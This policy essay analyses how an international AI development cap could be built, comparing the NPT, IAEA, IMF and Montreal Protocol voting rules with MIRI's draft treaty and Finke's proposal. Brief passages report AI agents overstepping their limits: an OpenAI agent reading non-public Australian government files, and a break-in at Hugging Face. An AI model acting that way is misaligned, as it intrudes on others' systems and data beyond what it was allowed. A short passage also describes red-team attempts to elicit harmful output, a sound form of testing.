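The unequal ratio alone does not explain why Japan left the Washington treaty. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League, where it had an equal vote and a veto. A government bent on expansion would probably have rejected even an equal limit once it got in the way. France also resented its low ratio and refused to extend it to smaller ships, but it stayed in the treaty. The ratio did give Japanese officers who wanted a larger navy a popular argument against the politicians who had signed.

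### When inequality breaks a regime

A regime can survive a great deal of resentment from states that have no better choice. Mexico and Ireland are among the loudest critics of the NPT's double standard, but they don't want a bomb, and leaving would not make them safer. India objected too, but it had a nuclear-armed rival and the scientists to build its own bomb, so it stayed out. Its refusal left the NPT with one fewer member. Japan's decision in 1934 to leave the Washington naval system was more dangerous, because Japan was one of the few states whose restraint that agreement needed. Once Japan left, the other naval powers had little reason to keep limiting themselves.

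Countries' alternatives to an agreement also change over time. Japan grew more confident between 1922 and 1934, and a country that can't build a weapon today may be able to in 20 years. Fixed privileges are most fragile where capabilities change quickly, which is a problem for any AI version of the NPT bargain.

Compensation can make up for a privilege only if it is delivered. Many of the promises that accompanied the NPT's 1995 extension remain unfulfilled. States finished the test ban treaty on time, but it has never taken effect. Talks on bomb material have produced no treaty, and the Middle East has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Ukraine fared worse after it gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the NPT in 1994. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain had assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later.

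The members that complain most at review conferences are not the ones that could do the most harm by leaving the NPT. South Korea, for example, has a nuclear-armed enemy, a large civilian nuclear industry and an American security guarantee as its main compensation for forgoing nuclear weapons. Its government supports the NPT and has never signed the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Yet a 2022 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 71 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

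## How many states an AI limit needs

South Korea's support matters to the NPT because South Korea could build a bomb. Similarly, the countries an AI limit needs depend on who could build the systems it forbids, and also on the limit's purpose.

If the aim is to slow the most advanced development, the United States and China could agree on a limit alone, and giving them a privilege would do little harm to other countries. But the privilege could hardly be an exemption, because only they would have much to give up. If the aim is to stop dangerous systems from spreading, the leading states could be exempt, but the limit would need help from every country where someone could train or run such a system. An exemption could therefore work only where the limit depends most on the consent of other states.

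### Developers and computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common index, found in January 2026 that every top model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that the best Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. In September 2026, President Trump claimed a bigger lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A government that believes it is that far ahead will offer less in return for China's restraint than one that thinks it is seven months ahead.

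Computing power is concentrated in the same two countries. In early 2025, Epoch's researchers listed the AI supercomputers they could identify. About 75 percent of the listed computing power was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. These figures are rough because the list covered only a minority of the world's AI chips.

Two states with a combined 90 percent of the world's AI computing power may not be enough to enforce a limit, because a state outside the agreement needs only enough computing power to train one dangerous system. If that takes 2 percent of the world's AI computing power for three months, a state with 1 percent could do it in six months, and a state with 0.1 percent could do it in five years. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing. The table assumes that the amount needed falls each year to a third of the previous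 year's level, roughly the rate Epoch AI estimated for language models up to 2023, and that the state buys no more chips.

| Share of today's computing power | Starting now | In one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 months | 2 months | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| 0.1% | 5 years | 20 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| 0.01% | 50 years | 17 years | 6 years | 22 months |

On these assumptions, a cap that only the two leaders observe would hold for a year or two before other states could exceed it. It might hold longer, because progress in training methods might slow, especially if the leading companies had to stop, and because other states lack experienced engineers. Eventually, though, the two leaders would need other countries to accept the cap, or a way to keep chips from those countries.

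### Models that anyone can download

Some countries don't need to train anything, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Epoch AI estimated that the best such "open-weight" models trailed the frontier by about a year in 2024 and about three months in 2025. It changed its method between the two estimates, so some of that drop may not be real.

Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face estimated that Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but other evidence also suggests that Chinese models are widely used. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* notes that Chinese products have gained users around the world partly because they cost less. It also reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese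 model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Clément Delangue, the company's co-founder, said the Chinese model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

A treaty cannot recall weights that people have already copied. It could stop the next release, but only if China agreed, and China's stated policy is to encourage open source. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called on countries to promote open-source ecosystems. This is a serious problem for NPT+, whose main attraction for a leading state is the freedom to go on developing AI. Chinese companies already have that freedom, and to join, China would have to give up open releases, which win it users abroad.

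### The countries that supply the chips

Making an advanced AI chip depends on companies in several countries. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it relies on German mirrors and lasers. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the most advanced chips. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals.

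Because every one of these steps is necessary, a single state can cut off a country's supply if the country can't replace what that state provides. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019 by withholding an export licence.

Supplier states have a strong position in any agreement that works by denying chips to others. They belong in its K-group, even though none of them leads in AI. The United States and China could not run the agreement without them, so the suppliers could ask for something in return.

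Supplier countries have less leverage over the leading AI states. The United States provides design software and parts that the suppliers' chip industries need, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on it for their security. Chips already in American data centres would keep working for years after a supplier cut off deliveries, so a Dutch refusal could slow the growth of American computing power but would not stop a training run that already had its chips. Suppliers have more leverage over China, though it may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the most advanced type of chipmaking machine, but it had not yet made working chips.

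### What the United States and China agreed

The United States and China talked about AI repeatedly in 2026. When US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials before the September summit in Washington, he said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

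The summit produced two agreements on AI. The White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is to take place by November. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

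Neither the United States nor China agreed to slow down AI. President Xi Jinping said at the White House that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Afterwards he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This is the realist explanation of why a leading state refuses equal terms.

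In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The incident channel was still not working a few days later. VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, cited sources saying that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly.

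Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. VOA reported that neither side had put the military understanding in a written statement after the talks. In 2024, by contrast, the White House published a narrower agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

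The Shenzhen understanding is the closest the two governments came to a limit on AI in 2026. It applies equally to both, which counts slightly against the claim that strong states accept only rules that favour them. However, it has no verification, and it may require only what both armies would have done anyway. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. Such a definition might require real changes from the Chinese army, which by his account has sought to use AI to act faster than its opponents.

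Competition over chips continued throughout. Washington tightened its export curbs days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China announced a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the summit produced no major breakthrough.

### What other governments signed

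Other countries made a broader proposal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, carries the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed.

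The signatories asked companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members, they said, should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. The text exempts nobody. It is more cautious than the Jakarta Post suggests in describing these as binding safety measures, since it proposes no cap on development and leaves open what states would have to do once a threshold was crossed.

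Some signatories had their own reasons to worry about systems built in the leading states. Two days after the Call appeared, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read non-public files.

In November the United States organised a different group, signing the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners. The signatories promised to protect AI supply chains and to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. All ten belong to Pax Silica. VOA paraphrased China's foreign ministry spokesperson as objecting to "closed, exclusive groupings".

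The table compares where the main chip suppliers and some other states stood.

| Place | Role | Signed the Call by 21 September | Signed the November declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading developer | No | Yes |
| China | Second-ranked developer | No | No |
| Netherlands | Chip-printing machines | Yes | No |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for those machines | Yes | No |
| Taiwan | Advanced chips | No | No |
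| Japan | Chip chemicals and tools | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Memory chips | No | Yes |
| Britain, India | Potential members of a wider regime | No | Yes |
| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Potential members of a wider regime | Yes | Yes |

Neither group includes all the suppliers whose help a chip-based regime would need, and neither includes China. Taiwan is a particular difficulty for a UN institution because it makes most of the chips the institution would aim to track but is not a UN member.

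The November declaration resembles the part of NPT+ that keeps technology from others, but it lacks the norms for members and the compensation for outsiders. It also treats China, one of the two leaders, as a state to guard against, while NPT+ would need China as a member. The declaration is therefore poor evidence that such a club could form.

Premier Li Qiang proposed China's own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2025. At the Security Council, Fu accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and said AI should not become a game for rich countries. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. This suggests that China, one of the two leading AI states, might accept common rules, but nobody will learn how far it would go as long as the United States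 refuses them.

The United States rejected international limits on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the risks were "not a reason to pause" development or constrain it with "new global governance structures". He urged other countries to legislate for their own people instead (Anews, *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’*, 2026).

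### Would a privilege have changed the American answer?

The realists are right that the two leading states have so far accepted no limit on AI development. But the year's diplomacy gives little evidence for the realists' remedy, because nobody publicly offered the United States a limit that came with a privilege.

It's also unclear how much the current American government would gain from a privilege. The government already restricts chip sales under its own laws, coordinates suppliers through Pax Silica and leaves its companies free to develop AI. It therefore has much of what NPT+ would give it, and it hasn't had to compensate anyone or accept rules on use. China's help in controlling open-weight models would be a gain, but the United States could get that only by making concessions to China.

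The opposite reading of the year is that the two leaders have started a process that could lead to limits. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The analogy is imperfect because those governments had been negotiating about tests since 1958. The exchange on testing methods that Bessent described could still help, because inspectors for any later cap would need agreed ways to measure what a model can do.

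The American refusal may also depend on who is in office. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on it. That declaration set no limits either. But the United States led in AI then too, so its lead cannot fully explain why it now rejects even a proposal to explore an institution. Britain, which did not sign the September Call, plans to seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

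Another possibility is that the American government doesn't believe the danger is large. DNA India reports that Trump has called warnings of catastrophe from AI a "hoax". If he means it, a limit on China's development is worth little to him as protection from catastrophe, and a privilege would not make up for that. A serious accident might do more to change American policy than better treaty terms, but the July break-in at Hugging Face apparently did not. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes Kratsios telling the Security Council in September 2025 that "we totally reject" centralised control and global governance of AI, and an official United States statement that year called attempts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". A year later, two months after the break-in, Kratsios gave the Council nearly the same answer.

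## Agreements that bind all states but give some more control

A later American government that wanted a limit on AI could accept the same obligations as every other state and ask for more control over how the agreement runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a full draft treaty of this kind.

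### What the draft treaty limits

The draft's rules for training depend on how many calculations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). No party may train a system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the run in advance, use only approved techniques and get written permission from inspectors at the site. Below 10²², anyone may train freely. Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips that Scher and colleagues use for comparison, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Any cluster larger than this has to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.

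These rules restrict the United States and China most. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much computation as the cap allows. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every training run in the monitored band, so companies in each country would need the other country's permission. A Brazilian company would also need permission from both, but Brazil would have no say over American or Chinese runs.

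The rules still leave the leaders some advantages. Companies could keep using models they had already trained, but could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to each. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025, and newcomers could never legally train models to match them. This is a mild version of the NPT's cut-off date. Military and intelligence data centres could also get lighter physical inspection, which Scher and colleagues admit other states might see as unfair.

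### Who decides

Article III sets up a Technical Body, which runs the inspections and keeps the detailed rules up to date, and an Executive Council above it. At first the Council has two members, the United States and China. It appoints the Technical Body's director-general, sets the budget, which its members pay, and approves surprise inspections. Both members must agree to each of these decisions, and either can veto the Technical Body's actions. In an emergency the director-general can change the training thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

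The Council can also amend the treaty by itself, and it is free to ignore amendments that other parties recommend. This gives it more power than the permanent members of the Security Council, who can block amendments to the UN Charter but cannot impose them.

Scher and colleagues argue for concentrating control because no agreement would work without the two leading AI states, and because a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. Requiring consensus should also stop a government from weakening the limits under short-term pressure. They allow for more than two members, since they expect other powerful states to bargain for seats and leave the outcome to the negotiators.

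Other states lose less by conceding extra control than by conceding an exemption. In the earlier example of one strong state and ten weak ones, each weak state gained 2 under a limit that bound the strong state and lost 1 if the strong state was exempt. Each could therefore accept a control privilege that reduced its gain by almost 2 without needing compensation.

It is less clear how much control is worth to the strong state. In that example, an equal limit left it 20 worse off. A veto would protect it from being outvoted or from having the rules turned against it, but would not restore the development it gave up, so the state would join only if it valued the veto at more than 20. If the limit left it only 5 worse off, a veto worth a little over 5 would be enough. Control can therefore win over a leader that is nearly willing to accept a limit but fears how others will run it, though it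 does little for one that mainly wants to stay ahead.

### If a Council member cheats

Suppose the United States suspects that China is training a forbidden system at a secret site. The United States can ask for a surprise inspection, but the Council approves these by consensus, so China can block it. Even if China agreed, it would have a say in choosing the inspectors. China could also block the Council from finding that a party has broken the treaty or from calling for sanctions.

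Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. The convention requires a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the vote. Under the draft, the accused state can stop an inspection by itself.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting the two leading states check on each other directly. Inspectors stay at declared sites without a Council vote each time, and the Technical Body must pass everything it learns to both governments. Each government also keeps its own satellites and spies, and every party promises not to conceal its activities from them.

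Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find an undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one of 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the training speeds they assume, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would pass the cap in just over a day and could do a run 100 times larger than the cap in about four months. A cluster of 1,000 would need over three years for that run. If Scher and colleagues are right about what intelligence services can find, the two governments' own services cover the most urgent danger fairly well.

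Once the United States had evidence, it could act without the Council. Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but a Council member could veto a finding against its own action. This arrangement resembles the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, but gives it a legal basis. China seems unlikely to treat an American strike on its territory as lawful because of a promise made years before, and the United States seems unlikely to do so in the opposite case.

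Under this draft, withdrawal is a poor remedy for a rival's cheating. A state must give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its most advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that left because its rival was cheating would spend a year giving these up while the rival kept cheating. The general law of treaties would let it suspend its duties towards a state in serious breach, and in practice it would probably just stop complying. Still, the exit rule makes the treaty harder to accept. By contrast, the arms treaties the United States has joined let it leave within months and keep what it had.

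Other parties are in a weaker position. If Canada suspected the United States, it could raise the matter with the Council and ask for an inspection, but the United States could block it. Canada has the same formal right to take protective action, but could hardly use that right against its neighbour.

### How existing bodies share control

Scher and colleagues say their Council emulates the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. The Board also privileges leading states, but much less than the Council does. The outgoing Board gives some seats to the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The agency's statute, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), set aside nine of these seats, plus one for the most advanced member in each region that had none of the nine. Members raised the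 nine to ten in the 1980s, after China joined. The agency's full membership elects 22 of the Board's current 35 members.

Each Board member has one vote and no veto. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, and most other questions need a simple majority. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against. Both could have vetoed any punishment if the case had gone to the Security Council.

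The test for a seat is technical, so a state can qualify by catching up, but the states already on the Board judge whether it has. Elected seats also cause trouble, because "arealess" states, which belong to none of the agency's regions, cannot stand for election. *A Negotiating History of the Composition of the IAEA Board of Governors* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, covers the politics of these states.

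At the International Monetary Fund, a member's votes depend mostly on its financial contribution. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the biggest ones, such as changing members' shares, need 85 percent. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, so it can block those decisions alone, although it can lose an ordinary vote. When its share was heading below 20 percent in the 1970s, members raised the required majority from 80 to 85 percent, so the United States kept its ability to block them. In 2010 members agreed to give more votes to China and other growing economies, but the change had to wait for the US Congress, which approved it in December 2015. Weighted votes can in principle follow shifts in power, but in practice the state with the blocking share controls how quickly they do.

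The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shares control between groups of states. Its first version weighted votes by how much of these chemicals each party used. Under the text reprinted in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), a 50 percent cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, accounting for two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Tightening the limits further required two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least half of consumption.

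In 1990 the parties replaced this consumption test. The amendment, which UNEP (the UN Environment Programme) publishes, requires a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other parties, on top of two-thirds overall, so neither group can outvote the other and no single state has a veto. Adjustments adopted under this rule bind every party without new ratification. *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), a consolidated text, lists adjustments as late as 2018, so sharing control has not prevented the parties from acting.

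The protocol also gave easier terms to weaker states. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay their cuts by ten years, a right the parties renewed in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996). Richer countries pay into a fund that covers developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes, and the fund's committee has equal numbers of members from each group. China and India stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create the fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

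None of these rules transfers easily to AI. The table applies each to a surprise inspection. For the IMF's rule, it weights votes by computing power, using Epoch's rough shares of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China.

| Voting rule | Could China alone block an inspection of itself? | Could the United States? | What other states could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Yes | Yes | Ask the Council to act |
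| IAEA: majority of 35 | No | No | Outvote both |
| IMF: 85 percent, by computing power | No | Yes | Nothing without the United States |
| Montreal: double majority, with the two leaders as one group | Yes | Yes | Block what the two leaders want |
| Chemical weapons: goes ahead unless three-quarters object | No | No | Vote to stop it |

China would never accept the IMF's rule with these weights, because the United States could also pass ordinary decisions alone. The Montreal rule would give the United States and China a veto each, since a majority of a two-member group is both members. It would still be better than the draft treaty for other states, because they could together reject an amendment that the United States and China had agreed on.

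### Four ways to narrow a privilege

**A duty to abstain from votes on one's own case** addresses the objection that the rule-makers can break their own rules. An AI treaty could apply this duty automatically to any state named in an inspection request, which would avoid the arguments over scope that weakened Article 27(3) of the UN Charter.

With only two Council members, though, abstention would leave the accuser as the sole judge. The chemical weapons rule works better here. If both the accuser and the accused had to stand aside, the inspection would go ahead because nobody would be left to stop it. Great powers would probably accept this for inspections, as they did on paper for chemical weapons, but much less likely for sanctions or force.

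**Thresholds that bind whoever crosses them** answer the complaint that a privilege goes to a fixed list of countries. The draft already limits training this way, and it could also give a Council seat to any party with, say, 5 percent of the world's computing power. That would reward countries for building up what the treaty controls. Existing members could also keep other countries below the threshold, because the draft requires Council consensus before anyone can sell chipmaking equipment to another party. The IAEA's vaguer test of technical advancement, with judges from outside the Council, would create less of a race. A great power that expected to stay above the threshold would lose little by agreeing, except that it would have to share the Council with more rivals.

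**A time limit** is meant to keep privileges from outlasting the power that justified them. The two Council seats could lapse after ten years unless a majority of all parties renewed them. The Council would have to be barred from amending this clause, or the two members could simply delete it. Both the United States and Russia have accepted arms treaties that expire, but no permanent member of the UN Security Council has accepted an expiring veto. The United States might prefer an expiring Chinese veto to a permanent one if it expected to pull further ahead, and China might agree if it expected to catch up. Both could sign with these expectations, even though at most one of them would turn out to be right.

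**Paid compensation** makes it worthwhile for other states to follow rules they don't control. The Montreal fund shows that this can work when the payment has a budget and the recipients help run the fund. The NPT's promises are looser. The draft treaty offers less than the Montreal fund. Parties may own AI chips and run existing models under supervision, while non-parties may not buy chips at all, so part of the reward for joining is avoiding a penalty. Of the four devices, compensation is probably the easiest for a great power to accept, because it costs money but doesn't reduce the great power's control. Since control stays the same, compensation doesn't help a country that fears the leaders will cheat.

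### How the limit would end

Control over the treaty includes deciding when it ends. The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of making AI systems safe and there are strong controls on misuse and a closely monitored international project to build advanced AI.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers this question for a similar cap signed by the NATO countries and China. He reviewed treaties from the Washington naval agreement to the Paris climate agreement and found that none includes a test for when it has achieved its purpose and can end. Most only include rules for how an unhappy member may leave.

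A good test is hard to write. A period without AI accidents would be easy to check, but it would be little evidence that more powerful systems are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments may not want to let it decide. Finke also considers a test in which paid attackers try to make a system produce harmful output. In one trial, nobody got through all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of attempts. When the developers opened a version to the public, several people did so within five days.

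He therefore recommends imposing the cap first and settling the test later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He chose four months because members would need to respond if an outsider started building a frontier data centre, and the fastest anyone has built one is about four months.

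The draft treaty keeps the cap until the United States and China both agree to raise it, so the more cautious of the two decides. Finke's plan instead lets the less cautious party decide, because the cap ends unless the parties agree to keep it. If China were ready to relax the cap after five years and the United States only after fifteen, the cap would last fifteen years under the draft treaty but could end after five under Finke's plan.

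A great power would find Finke's terms easier to sign, because it would never need its rival's permission to resume development. The terms also give companies a date to prepare for. Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to build faster, which might force governments to tighten the rules further. If unanimity looks unlikely, he suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide for everyone. If that group were the United States and China, his plan would resemble the draft treaty's Council, except that a deadlock between them would end the cap instead of preserving it.
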